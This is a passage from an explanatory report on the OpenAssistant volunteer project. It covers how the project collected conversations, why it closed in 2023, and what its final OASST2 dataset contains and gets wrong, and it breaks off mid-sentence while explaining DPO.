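# The end of OpenAssistant in late 2023 and its final dataset, OASST2

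## What OpenAssistant was and how it collected conversations

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT. LAION, a German non-profit for open machine-learning data, organised it. The project began in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members of the public wrote conversations on the project's website, as either the user or the assistant, and rated one another's messages. The team published the results as a free dataset and trained chat models on them. In October 2023 Yannic Kilcher, the project's best-known founder, announced in a video that it was over, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAssistant is Completed*.

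Kilcher had a popular YouTube channel. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* lists the other founders as Andreas Köpf, who led the technical work; Christoph Schuhmann, a founder of LAION who led the organisation; and Huu Nguyen of the AI company Ontocord. LAION was already known for its image datasets, which, as Hahn wrote in *OpenAssistant*, had made the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. The first volunteers came from the LAION and Kilcher servers on Discord, a chat platform. An early project page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, described the goal in those words and pointed to a code repository named Open-Chat-GPT. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's repository to 13 December 2022.

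In their December 2022 slides, OpenAssistant's *Vision & Roadmap*, the founders described an assistant that would look things up with search engines, operate other software and run on consumer hardware. They promised a usable first version for January 2023. The team saw data as the main obstacle. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the paper on the project's first dataset, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argued that human feedback is expensive to gather and that its owners often keep it private. Most open datasets at the time came from querying existing language models, which the team thought limited the data's quality and variety.

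### The plan taken from InstructGPT

The team took its method from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which explained how to make a language model follow instructions. After its initial training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The InstructGPT procedure corrects this in three stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on example conversations written by people, so that it imitates the replies. OpenAssistant gave the model whole conversations as input but trained it to predict only the assistant's words. According to its roadmap, the project needed about 50,000 demonstrations, compared with 13,000 for the same stage of InstructGPT.

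Next, people rank several replies to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good a reply is. It learns from pairs. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y in conversation x, and suppose people preferred reply A to reply B. Training then reduces

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when A scores well above B and large when the model has the order wrong. A prompt with K ranked replies yields K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so four replies give six comparisons and two replies give only one.

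The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes replies to prompts that have no answer yet, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the fine-tuned model towards replies that score highly. Too much of this training produces text that scores well because of quirks in the reward model but doesn't suit human readers. The developers therefore added a penalty that grows as the model's word choices move away from those of the original fine-tuned version.

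OpenAssistant departed from InstructGPT's recipe at the ranking stage. InstructGPT used people's rankings of replies written by a model. OpenAssistant initially planned to do the same, but instead used volunteers' rankings of other volunteers' replies, because it was already collecting them for quality control. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this weakened the RLHF models, which did not improve on the supervised ones as uniformly as InstructGPT had. Their RLHF model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 1068 on a chat rating judged by another language model, compared with 979 for a supervised model of the same size, but it scored 0.15 on a programming test, compared with the supervised model's 0.20. The team planned to test the suspicion using rankings of its own models' replies.

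### What volunteers did

The dataset consists of conversation trees. A conversation tree is an initial prompt with all the replies that branch from it, each of which can have its own replies. A thread is one path through the tree from the initial prompt to a later message. In an example from the dataset card that OpenAssistant published with its first release, OASST1, someone asks why we can't divide by zero and receives two different answers. Someone in the prompter's role replies to the second answer, complaining that maths is confusing and bringing up irrational numbers, which a further assistant reply explains.

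The website gave volunteers one small task at a time, so nobody had to write a whole conversation and even a single message was usable. Volunteers could choose a task or get a random one, weighted toward what the project needed most. OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP* slides, dated 4 January 2023, gave 15 January as the expected start of crowdsourcing. A public call for data, *We Need Your Help!* by Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues (2023), followed on 5 February.

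Writing an initial prompt was the easiest task to start and a particularly popular one. The guidelines called for real-life requests in varied phrasing and prohibited prompts that tried to trick the assistant or that it could only properly refuse. Contributors who replied as the prompter had few quality requirements to meet. The team wanted variety in these replies, such as follow-up questions, clarifications and changes of mind.

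Replying as the assistant took more effort than any other task. Volunteers had to give only information they could back with credible sources, warn readers about the risks in medical, legal or chemical questions, and keep replies concise. They were not allowed to paste text from ChatGPT. Many still said they enjoyed this task most because the topics were so varied.

The remaining tasks were labelling and ranking. In a labelling task, a volunteer read one message and the conversation before it, marked whether the message was spam or broke a guideline (hate speech, personal information, the wrong language), and rated it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* told volunteers to skip a reply if they could not verify its facts. In a ranking task, volunteers ordered two or more assistant replies to the same message, giving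 priority to accuracy and helpfulness. They were supposed to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one and above a false one, and to ignore length.

### From prompt to finished tree

The software kept each tree in one of ten states, listed in LAION's *Get Message Tree State*. A tree began in "initial_prompt_review", where several volunteers labelled the prompt before anyone answered it. This check mattered because potentially several dozen later tasks in the tree depended on the prompt. If the labels showed spam or unsuitable content, the tree went to "aborted_low_grade" and stopped there.

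Prompts arrived much faster than people could answer them, so the software drew prompts at random to grow into conversations. Until they were drawn, prompts waited in the state "prompt_lottery_waiting". Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, at most 100 trees could be active at once, and the site stopped asking for new prompts in a language when 1,000 were already waiting. The paper places the draw before the review, but the dataset card counts waiting prompts among those with a positive review, so at least some prompts passed review before waiting. Most prompts were still waiting when the team exported OASST1. Of its 66,497 trees, 52,159 (78 percent) consist of a single unanswered prompt.

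A tree chosen in the draw entered the state "growing", and the website issued reply and labelling tasks for it until it reached its target size. The target in the published settings was nine messages, with at most two replies to any message and one prompter follow-up for each assistant reply. For example, a tree could have a prompt, two answers, a follow-up to each answer and two answers to each follow-up. Its nine messages needed three reviews each, or 27 in total, and its three pairs of competing answers needed three rankings each, or nine in total. Counting the nine writing tasks, the tree required 45 separate unpaid tasks. The team changed the settings during collection, so this is an illustration and not an average, but the completed trees in OASST1 were close to this size, averaging 8.4 messages.

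Ranking had its own states, including "backlog_ranking" for trees held back until open ranking tasks ran low. A tree that had completed collection and review was marked "ready_for_export"; this report calls such trees "ready trees". Late in the process, a moderator could still stop a tree ("halted_by_moderator"), and the software stopped one automatically when more than 25 volunteers had declined to reply to one of its messages. Replies that drew more than four red flags disappeared automatically.

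### Unpaid people and donated machines

Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks for points and places on leaderboards. The project's front page also promised merchandise to the top contributors. A large part of the points for a message came later, from other users' judgments. An assistant reply earned more if others ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if they marked it as spam. Moderators had a page called the Trollboard, which sorted users by the down-votes, reports and negative labels on their messages. There were far fewer moderators than users, and they could use the page to decide where to look first.

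Text from ChatGPT was a constant problem. Moderators banned people they caught submitting it and deleted their messages, and the team searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that some of it would have gone undetected. LAION suggested that reviewers use automatic detectors, but warned that these could also wrongly flag text written by humans.

The team surveyed 270 contributors through Discord. About 62 percent found the tasks enjoyable and 41 percent found them repetitive, while over 95 percent were glad to have taken part. The respondents were still active in the project's chat, so the results probably overstate how satisfied contributors were overall. The paper reports that 89 percent of annotators were male and that the median age was 26. A small number of heavy users wrote a significant share of the dataset, so it presumably reflects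 their interests more than the total number of volunteers suggests.

Developers volunteered too, and Ecosyste.ms counts 326 people who committed code to the repository. They built the website, two Discord bots that people could also use to contribute data, a central server that stored the trees and handed out tasks, and a separate service that ran the finished models. They also wrote the training code and scripts for gathering more instruction data from the web.

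Redmond AI donated the computing power for training. Stability AI and Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models and datasets, donated it for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Weights & Biases provided its software for managing machine-learning work, and LAION gave legal input and acted as the contact for the website. Training needs computing power only until the run ends, but a free public chat needs it for as long as the chat stays open. The collection site also needed servers and moderators for as long as it accepted messages.

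### The release of April 2023

On 15 April 2023, about three months after the date in its roadmap, the team released OASST1, its first models and a free public chat. The dataset holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, arranged in 66,497 trees, and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed, and language models wrote 8,576 of the messages. The team counted 10,968 trees as complete, and its file of ready trees, cleaned of spam and deleted messages, holds 10,364. According to team member Oliver Stanley (2023), the models were built on Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 30 billion. Anyone could use the Pythia version commercially, but Meta's licence restricted the LLaMA version to research. Both were trained with supervised fine-tuning only; the team also released a reward model, but RLHF was still to come. The Decoder, a German news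 site on AI, reported a comparison by volunteers in which the answers came close to those of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In automatic tests on OpenAI Evals, a collection of benchmarks, however, a later Pythia version scored only 0.10, compared with 0.87 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

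## Why and how the project ended

The team wound OpenAssistant down over about six weeks in the autumn of 2023. Kilcher posted first in the project's Discord announcements channel, on 28 September. His message apparently left the project's future open. On GitHub, JuliaBonita accused the team, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, of not keeping its supporters informed. Andrew Maguire, a volunteer who had co-written the paper on OASST1, pointed to the Discord message in reply, but he still wrote of the project's death as a possibility and expected another update soon.

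Kilcher publicly announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October. The next day the team published a post with the same title, "OpenAssistant is completed", on the project blog. On 7 November it added a note to the README, the code repository's introductory page, saying that the project was completed and thanking everyone who had contributed. On 12 November it rewrote LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions*, changing the answers about how far along the project was and how people could contribute to say that it had concluded.

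Collection continued for at least 12 days after the announcement, since OASST2 includes messages up to 5 November. Kilcher said that the team was "still collecting" in an interview with Jon Krohn, which the Super Data Science podcast published on 21 November, though they may have recorded it some weeks earlier.

### The founders' other work

A team member gave the plainest explanation on GitHub after the closure, in a reply to JuliaBonita. They wrote that the "core problem" was that all the founders had other obligations (jobs, companies, other projects) and the project lacked qualified volunteers who wanted to contribute or take over its management.

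Kilcher's circumstances fit this. He was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss start-up that makes search software for law firms. When a listener to Krohn's podcast asked how he managed both a company and a YouTube channel, he said it was getting harder now that other people's jobs depended on him. He sometimes stopped answering email when he was overwhelmed, and for more than half a year he hadn't found time to invoice some of his sponsors. He wasn't talking about OpenAssistant, and Krohn never asked him why it had closed. Still, someone too busy to send invoices would probably also struggle to run a volunteer project and keep its followers informed.

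His workload can't be the whole explanation, though. He told Krohn that he was "mostly the noisemaker" and that others had done considerably more of the work. For the project to stall, those people had to be short of time too, as the team member claimed in the comment.

### Infrastructure, moderation and computing power

According to Willison, the team declared the project a success in Kilcher's video because other groups were using its data to train their models, but admitted that running the infrastructure and the moderation teams took more effort than it could continue to justify. Both are hard to scale down, because they take about as much work on days when few people write anything.

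"Infrastructure" could mean the collection website, the public chat or both. The chat needed far more computing power, so it is reasonable to infer that a shortage of donated machines forced the closure, but the team did not say so in its GitHub comment or its FAQ. LAION gave the opposite order of events in the FAQ, writing that the free chat ended "due to the project's conclusion". Maguire came closest to citing money when he remarked that funding such a project is "hard and expensive", but he was still waiting for news himself and was guessing at a more boring explanation than the ones JuliaBonita had raised.

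### How far participation fell

The sizes of the two datasets are consistent with the claim that volunteers had become scarce. Kilcher and colleagues counted 161,443 messages in the full export of OASST1, which covers the 86 days to 12 April 2023 and averages about 1,880 messages a day. The full export of OASST2 covers another 207 days and has 47,141 more messages. That is about 230 for each additional day, a fall of about 88 percent.

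The comparison is approximate because the team did not filter the two exports in the same way. The increase is also a net figure, so any message removed after April lowers it. The website's cap on waiting prompts may also explain some of the fall. Unanswered prompts made up nearly a third of the messages in OASST1, and without them the rate for the first period drops to about 1,270 a day. Even if the later growth contained no unanswered prompts, the rate would still have fallen by 82 percent.

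The average for the second period probably overstates how active the project was in the autumn. The public release on 15 April, three days into that period, brought a burst of attention. LAION wrote on the project blog that YouTube was "on fire (almost as much as our servers)" with videos about OpenAssistant. Many of the 47,141 messages presumably date from those weeks. Kilcher similarly told Krohn that the early months had been a special time when people came and contributed, but that interest had since "waned" and people had moved on.

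The team member's comment was about people able to develop and manage the project, whereas everything above concerns people who wrote messages. GitHub provides a rough measure of the first group, because it numbers bug reports, feature requests and proposed code changes in one sequence. In LAION's list of open issues, number 3603 dates from 24 July 2023, number 3691 from 17 September and number 3720 from 28 October. People therefore opened about 16 items a day between the repository's creation in December 2022 and 24 July. The rate fell to 1.6 a day from then until mid-September, and to 0.7 over the next six weeks. Ordinary users file some of these items, so they reflect general interest as well as development work. But activity had dropped by about 90% before Kilcher posted anything on Discord, which makes the shortage of qualified volunteers credible.

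Cause and effect could run both ways. Founders who are busy elsewhere have less time to review code or recruit successors, and contributors who get no response tend to leave.

The falling numbers also help explain why the team could no longer justify the overhead. If running and moderating the website took the same effort every day from January to November, each message required about eight times as much effort in the second period as in the first.

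### A changed field

Kilcher told Krohn that when OpenAssistant started, the open-source community lacked both good base models (models with only their initial training) and the conversation data to turn them into assistants. By the autumn of 2023, the shortage of base models had largely ended. In July, Meta had released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially, along with a version tuned for chat. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had released another strong open model, Falcon.

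Fine-tuning also took fewer computing resources by then. Kilcher mentioned low-rank adapters, which leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a small correction to them. If a layer of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million. An adapter instead trains two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and their product is the correction. Together they have only 65,536 numbers to train. Kilcher said such tools made it "super straightforward" for anyone to train a model, so the lasting part of OpenAssistant was its data.

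He also said that contributing had become harder since "giant companies and entire nation-states" had joined in, citing government-backed Arab universities as an example. He may have had Falcon in mind. He advised individuals to take the models that large organisations release and find odd, inventive uses for them that no product company would think of.

Kilcher said this in answer to a question about how to encourage open-source AI in general, not about why the project closed. The new models also helped OpenAssistant. LAION lists fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Falcon among the project's releases, and a good conversation dataset is more useful when there are better models to train on it.

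The new models did weaken the case for volunteers running their own free chat. *Open Assistant* (loleg, 2023) gives an example from a hack night connected with DINAcon 2023, a Swiss conference where Kilcher had presented the project. The OpenAssistant chat was no longer available, and the organisers used HuggingChat, a free service running Llama 2, to write programming challenges based on OpenAssistant's README. They still hoped the project would continue in another form, because they thought Europe needed an alternative to ChatGPT. The new models probably made it easier for the team to stop, but it is an inference that they drove the decision.

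### The argument on GitHub

JuliaBonita opened the GitHub thread before the video came out, complaining of silence, broken promises and the "excuses" that the team would eventually release. The project's homepage mentioned creating a revolution, and Kilcher's videos had presented OpenAssistant as a counterweight to the dominance of large technology companies. JuliaBonita therefore rejected the defence, made in another thread, that the project had only ever meant to build a public dataset. Downloadable models were some consolation, but only for the few people with the hardware to run them.

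JuliaBonita also argued that the enthusiasm behind OpenAssistant had taken months to build, and that an unexplained collapse would make people hesitate before giving their time to the next open project. JuliaBonita added that silence invited speculation that the team were scammers or had sold out to a large company, and did not accept lack of money as an excuse, arguing that funding follows leaders who publish realistic plans and honest progress reports.

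Maguire agreed that communication had been poor and that the community deserved better, but he objected to the tone of JuliaBonita's post. He wrote that OpenAssistant had no business model and that the people running it were basically volunteers with jobs and lives. In a scattered project, he said, this could happen without anyone making a mistake or meaning harm. He asked JuliaBonita to consider how such a post would make those people feel. JuliaBonita answered that LAION was a legal organisation with accounts to balance, so it had a business model whatever anyone called it. JuliaBonita added that probably fewer than one percent of the people who cared about OpenAssistant were on its Discord server, and that large projects put important news on their homepages.

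That percentage was a guess, but the dates support the point behind it. People who did not use Discord heard from Kilcher 26 days later than those who did, and the code repository carried no notice until two weeks after the video. In a copy of the README that Ecosyste.ms updated in March 2025, the text under the closing note still invites readers to log in, chat with the assistant and take on tasks. JuliaBonita offered no evidence for the darker speculation, and the team's explanation was as ordinary as Maguire had expected.

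Another commenter sided with JuliaBonita but thought both sides were missing the real weakness, which was that anyone who relies on a model running on someone else's servers can lose access at any time, whatever the owners intend. The commenter's graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory, well above what most people own, and they considered "available for everyone" utopian for any model too large to fit on it. JuliaBonita proposed to address the same weakness by rebuilding OpenAssistant along the lines of Petals, which splits a large model across many volunteers' computers, so that no single sponsor could end OpenAssistant by withdrawing.

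The team member who named the founders' other obligations also invited anyone who wanted to take over and revive the project to get in touch on Discord. The offer suggests that the founders did not think the work was exhausted. Apparently no one took over the project, as the README still described it in March 2025 as finished.

### Completed or abandoned

The team called OpenAssistant "completed", while its critics thought the team had given up. Readers can check both descriptions against the README's three-step plan, which was adapted from InstructGPT.

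The first step was to collect more than 50,000 human-written pairs of prompt and response. OpenAssistant probably reached this by April 2023. The team's published settings aimed for trees of nine messages, and in a tree of that size six are assistant replies. If the 10,364 ready trees in OASST1, which average 8.4 messages each, had a similar mix, they contain roughly 58,000 replies. These are spread over many languages, so there are fewer for training a model in any one of them.

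The second step was to train a reward model on rankings of a model's replies, but the team used rankings of volunteers' replies instead. It also carried out the third step, RLHF, and released the resulting models. The plan in the README was then to repeat the second and third steps with the improved model. LAION does not mention any such repetition in its summary of the project's releases.

In the README, the team also promised to go further than replicating ChatGPT. The assistant was to have the abilities described in the founders' slides and do meaningful work, and anyone would be able to personalise or extend it. The team made a start on this with plugins for its chat, which existed by August 2023, when a user reported a bug in switching between them. The models were also supposed to be small enough for consumer hardware, but LAION conceded in the FAQ that even the smallest, with 7 billion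 parameters, were "challenging" to run on it. They fitted on a single professional graphics card, or on more common ones after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

"Completed" fairly describes the data collection and one pass through the three steps, but not the assistant, which was still far short of the team's own description when they stopped. The founders had half expected to run out of time. LAION's principles for developers included getting a first version out quickly, "while we still have momentum". The team did so, and after the project lost momentum they still prepared a final export of everything that volunteers had written up to 5 November.

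## What the final dataset contains and how it differs from the first

The last message in OASST2 dates from 5 November 2023. Andreas Köpf created a repository for the dataset on Hugging Face on 24 December, according to the commit history of OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023). The project's README announced the release, apparently on 6 January 2024. On the project's website, LAION calls OASST2 the "final published" dataset.

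### Files and fields

The dataset card, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, describes four exports:

- **Ready trees:** 13,854 trees with 135,174 messages. OpenAssistant considers this export sufficient for most supervised fine-tuning and reward model training.
- **All trees:** 70,642 trees with 208,584 messages, including unanswered prompts and trees that moderators or the software stopped.
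- **Spam:** 19,296 messages that someone deleted or reviewers rejected. Many had only the wrong language tag, so this file is not all junk.
- **Prompts:** 64,592 initial prompts that passed review. They could be useful for RLHF.

The first two exports each come in two layouts, one with replies nested inside trees and one with a flat list of messages. Each message in the flat list carries the ID of its parent, so a short program can rebuild the trees. The team also uploaded the ready messages as a table, with 128,575 for training and 6,599 for validation. The dataset is small by machine learning standards, and the largest file in OpenAssistant's *oasst2* is about 75 megabytes compressed.

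Each message has its text, a role (prompter or assistant), a language tag, a time stamp and an author ID. Other fields record how many volunteers reviewed it, whether it passed review, whether someone deleted it, and its rank among the replies to the same message, where 0 is the best. Labels such as quality are averages of volunteers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A sample message on the card has a quality score of 0.416 from three volunteers, which would fit one rating of 0.25 and two of 0.5.

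The dataset also includes scores from Detoxify, an automatic classifier that estimates how toxic, obscene or threatening a text is. In OASST1, the team used it on only five languages (English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian). The same seems true of OASST2, because 111,448 ready messages have a score, which is within 22 of the number of ready messages in those languages. Two other fields, "synthetic" and "model_name", identify messages written by a language model.

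### Growth since April

The table combines the counts on the two dataset cards with the number of waiting prompts that Kilcher and colleagues reported for OASST1.

| | OASST1 | OASST2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | 12 April 2023 | 5 November 2023 | |
| Ready trees | 10,364 | 13,854 | +34% |
| Messages in ready trees | 88,838 | 135,174 | +52% |
| Messages per ready tree | 8.6 | 9.8 | +14% |
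| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 | +6% |
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 | +29% |
| Prompts waiting for an answer | 52,159 | 44,550 | −15% |
| Language tags | 35 | 41 | |

Messages grew much faster than trees because volunteers were answering old prompts. A prompt waiting for replies already counts as a tree with one message, so each reply adds a message but no tree. The number of waiting prompts fell by 7,609, and probably more than that left the queue, since people were still adding new ones.

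Fewer than half of those prompts seem to have become finished conversations, because the number of ready trees rose by only 3,490. When collection stopped, 3,102 trees were still growing, moderators or the software had halted 3,089, and 4,319 prompts were still under review. The settings published with OASST1 allowed only 100 active trees at a time, so the team had presumably relaxed that limit. Prompts would then have left the queue faster than the remaining volunteers could complete the trees.

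The ready trees also became larger. The ready export gained 13.3 messages for every tree added, well above the target of nine in the published settings. Either the later trees had a higher target or volunteers added messages to older trees. But some of the difference comes from messages that should not be in the file.

### Deleted messages in the ready file

According to the card, the ready export leaves out spam and deleted messages, but the card's statistics list 4,376 of the export's 135,174 messages as deleted and only 129,517 as "accepted".

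OpenAssistant does not define "accepted", but the meaning is fairly clear from the full export. Of its 208,584 messages, 189,288 are accepted, and the other 19,296 exactly match the number in the spam file. An accepted message is therefore one that nobody deleted and reviewers did not reject. By that definition, the ready file wrongly includes 5,657 messages, of which 4,376 were deleted and the other 1,281 failed review.

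If we count only accepted messages, the ready data grew by 46 percent instead of 52. This assumes that the ready file of OASST1 contains only accepted messages, which OpenAssistant promised on the first dataset card without giving counts to check it against. If that file contains other messages too, the true figure is somewhat above 46 percent.

Anyone training a model on the ready file should use the "deleted" and "review_result" fields to remove these messages, along with every reply below them, which would otherwise answer something that is no longer there. A toxicity filter can't replace this step. In OASST1, Kilcher and colleagues found that deleted messages had an average obscenity score of about 2 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the ones they kept. Most of the deleted messages were still not toxic, and moderators may have removed them for factual errors or bad grammar.

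The description of the prompts file has a similar problem. The file is supposed to contain only the prompts of ready and waiting trees, but it has 64,592 prompts, and there are only 58,404 such trees, with one prompt each. The file's total is 23 fewer than the number of trees that were neither under review nor aborted for low quality, so it probably also includes prompts from trees that were still growing or that someone had halted.

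### Languages and topics

English makes up 48 percent of the ready messages, Spanish 21 percent, Russian 10 percent, Chinese 6 percent and German 5 percent.

Over time, the combined share of English and Spanish, the project's two largest languages, fell from 71 percent of messages in the full export to 64 percent. Chinese more than doubled, from 4,962 messages to 11,205, and Russian grew by 76 percent, while Spanish grew by only 10 percent. Kilcher and colleagues credited much of the early Spanish activity to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and thanked Carlos Santana in particular for promoting the website.

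The six new language tags include Bavarian, with 217 messages, and Swabian, with 23. But a language can appear in the full export and have few or no usable conversations. Only 28 of the 41 tags appear in the ready file, where Korean drops from 1,635 messages to 24 and Swedish from 763 to one.

The team found 33 topics in the English part of OASST1, from cooking and music to biology and quantum physics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. There is no such analysis for OASST2, although its dataset card links to an interactive map of the English prompts.

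### From one tree to training examples

Before training, developers have to split each tree into threads for supervised fine-tuning and into pairs of replies for a reward model. The file format guide in OpenAssistant's *oasst data* shows the full tree about dividing by zero, which has ten messages and is small enough to work through by hand.

The opening prompt, Q1, has two answers, A1 and A2. Q2 is a follow-up question to A1 and has two answers, A3 and A4. Q3 is a follow-up to A2 and has three answers, A5, A6 and A7.

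Seven threads end in an assistant reply, one for each answer. Two of them, the ones that stop at A1 and A2, are only the beginnings of longer threads. That leaves five full threads:

1. Q1 → A1 → Q2 → A3
2. Q1 → A1 → Q2 → A4
3. Q1 → A2 → Q3 → A5
4. Q1 → A2 → Q3 → A6
5. Q1 → A2 → Q3 → A7

Training on every assistant reply in each thread uses A1 twice, A2 three times, and each final answer once. Replies near the top of a tree therefore get more weight, regardless of quality.

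Developers can use the ranks to be more selective. Keeping only the best reply at every fork reduces this tree to one thread. Kilcher and colleagues trained a version of Falcon on only the top-ranked threads of OASST1. It scored 1192 on a chat rating based on a language model's judgments, compared with 1053 for a version trained on OASST1 mixed with other datasets. On OpenAI Evals, the selective version scored lower than the mixed one, 0.26 compared with 0.44. The two versions differed in more than the selection of threads, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the ranks.

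A reward model needs comparisons instead. Only replies to the same message are comparable, so each fork has its own ranking, and a ranking of k replies gives k(k−1)/2 pairs. A1 and A2 give one pair, A3 and A4 give another, and the three answers to Q3 give three. If volunteers preferred A6 to A5 and A5 to A7, those three pairs are A6 over A5, A6 over A7 and A5 over A7. For each pair, the model's input also includes the conversation up to that point, here Q1, A2 and Q3.

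The tree yields five pairs. Pooling all seven answers would give 21, but most would compare answers to different questions. The number of pairs rises quickly at larger forks. Ranks in the data run from 0 to 15, and 16 ranked replies make 120 pairs. To stop such forks from dominating, the team divided the training loss for each fork by its number of pairs, so each of the three pairs under Q3 counts for a third.

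### How the team merged conflicting rankings

These pairs depend on a single ranking for each fork, but under the published settings three volunteers ranked every set of replies, and they did not always agree. The team merged their rankings with a variant of a voting method called ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. As Kilcher and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

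1. For every two replies, count how many volunteers preferred one to the other.
2. Sort these preferences from the most votes to the fewest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would form a circle with those already accepted.
4. Put the reply that no accepted preference places below another at the top of the list, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

In the paper's example, two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two prefer A to B. The method accepts these preferences, then skips the third volunteer's preference for B over A because it would contradict them. The merged order is A, B, C.

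The third step matters most when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose three volunteers rank the replies A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. No order can satisfy all three majorities, so the method drops the weakest, C over A, and again returns A, B, C.

This works less well with only three volunteers. If their rankings of three replies form a circle, each majority is two votes to one, so none is weaker than the others and the result depends on which one the software happens to process last. Kilcher and colleagues do not describe a rule for such ties.

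The released files contain only the merged rank. A reply that won three to nothing looks the same as one that won two to one, so a developer cannot give more weight to clear preferences or try another way of merging the votes.

### Whether volunteers ranked the project's own models

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues still planned to collect rankings of replies generated by their own fine-tuned models. OASST2 contains little sign that they did so.

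The ready messages appear to contain no model-written replies. In Hugging Face's data preview, the "synthetic" field has only one value, false in the visible rows, and the model-name field is empty. None of the four exports is a separate set of rankings of model replies, and OpenAssistant gives no count of such rankings on the dataset card.

The full export, by contrast, probably still contains the 8,576 model-written messages in OASST1, and volunteers evidently ranked at least one of them. The sample message on the card, a story set in the winter of 2035, was written by one of the project's early supervised models and has rank 0, the best. But the same sample was already on the OASST1 card, so it isn't evidence of a later effort. Anyone with the full export could settle this by counting the ranked messages after 12 April that have "synthetic" set to true.

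### Thin documentation and a narrow group of writers

The team published no paper on OASST2. The dataset card links to the OASST1 paper, whose October version came out before collection had ended. The closest thing to a record of how the team made the final files is "generate_oasst2", a notebook (a document that mixes code and explanation). A contributor submitted it to the project's code repository in *Prepare oasst2 dataset*, a pull request (a proposed code change) that was still unmerged in June 2024. The notebook might explain the leftover messages in the ready file, but most people who download the dataset will never come across it.

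Our information about the contributors also comes from the first release. The figure of 89.1 percent male is from the Discord survey, which only about 2 percent of the OASST1 volunteers answered. The heavy users who wrote much of the dataset were probably the most likely to respond, so the figure may describe the people who wrote the text better than the volunteers as a whole.

The heavy users' share may have grown after April. The dataset gained roughly 230 messages a day from then on, which a few dozen regulars could have written. To reduce such biases, Kilcher and colleagues suggested more constrained tasks, such as starting a conversation from a random Wikipedia page. With OASST2's author IDs, researchers can measure the imbalance directly or limit how many messages they use from any one person.

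## What stayed available and who has used it

OpenAssistant's files are still free to download, though nobody appears to maintain them. The parts of the project that needed a running service have closed.

| Part | Can people still use it? | Last known update |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | No | Closed in late 2023 |
| Collection site | No longer takes contributions | Last message 5 November 2023 |
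| Code | Yes | 17 August 2024 |
| Models | Yes, but the original LLaMA versions also require Meta's files | 2023 |
| OASST1 | Yes | 2023 |
| OASST2 | Yes | Data December 2023, dataset card early 2024 |

In the FAQ, LAION suggested replacing the chat by running a model on one's own hardware or using one of the Spaces, small web apps that Hugging Face hosts. LAION warned that some of the models were unfinished and could give poor answers.

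The code repository had 291 open issues when Ecosyste.ms checked it in March 2025. LAION had not made it read-only by archiving it, so people could still report bugs although the team had left. Good First Issue's *LAION-AI repositories*, a directory of easy tasks for new programmers, showed the same last commit in July 2026 and still listed 11 tasks in OpenAssistant. LAION itself was still active, with commits to other repositories in January and February 2026. Newcomers could easily miss that OpenAssistant had ended, because its README and LAION's documentation site still carried invitations to try the assistant.

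In January 2026, the European Open Source AI Index, which records the openness of AI systems, still listed the Pythia model's weights, its training code and OASST1 as available. Some of the training logs, which recorded the hardware used, were no longer accessible.

OASST2 had the same data files in October 2025 as in December 2023, according to the file history on OpenAssistant's Hugging Face page. This is useful for research because everyone who downloads the dataset gets the same messages. But the ready file still contains the 5,657 deleted or rejected messages.

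LAION also mentions "three datasets" in the FAQ without naming them. One must be OASST1. The others are probably OASST2, which the team was preparing when it rewrote the page, and a selection of top-ranked threads that it exported in August 2023.

### Terms of reuse

The code and the data are both under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they pass on the licence and its notices. The team named a Creative Commons licence for the data in early announcements, but the OASST2 dataset card and the FAQ both list Apache 2.0.

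Each model has the same licence as the base model the team started from. Meta's licence for the original LLaMA did not allow the team to publish a modified copy, so the team published "XOR weights", which record only how its model differs from Meta's.

XOR compares two files bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If four bits in Meta's file are 1011 and the same four in OpenAssistant's model are 1101, the published file contains 0110. Anyone with Meta's file can XOR 1011 with 0110 to recover 1101. The published file is useless without Meta's file, and even a slightly different version of Meta's file would produce a broken model. The models based on Llama 2 do not need this step.

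### Models trained on OASST2

H2O.ai, a machine-learning software company, was among the first to use the final dataset. *H2O-Danube-1.8B Technical Report* (Singer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and its reference list shows that the team had OASST2 by 15 January 2024. The team used 157,000 examples from four datasets, including OASST2, for supervised fine-tuning, but the report does not give OASST2's share.

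They also used OASST2's rankings, for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, DPO reduces

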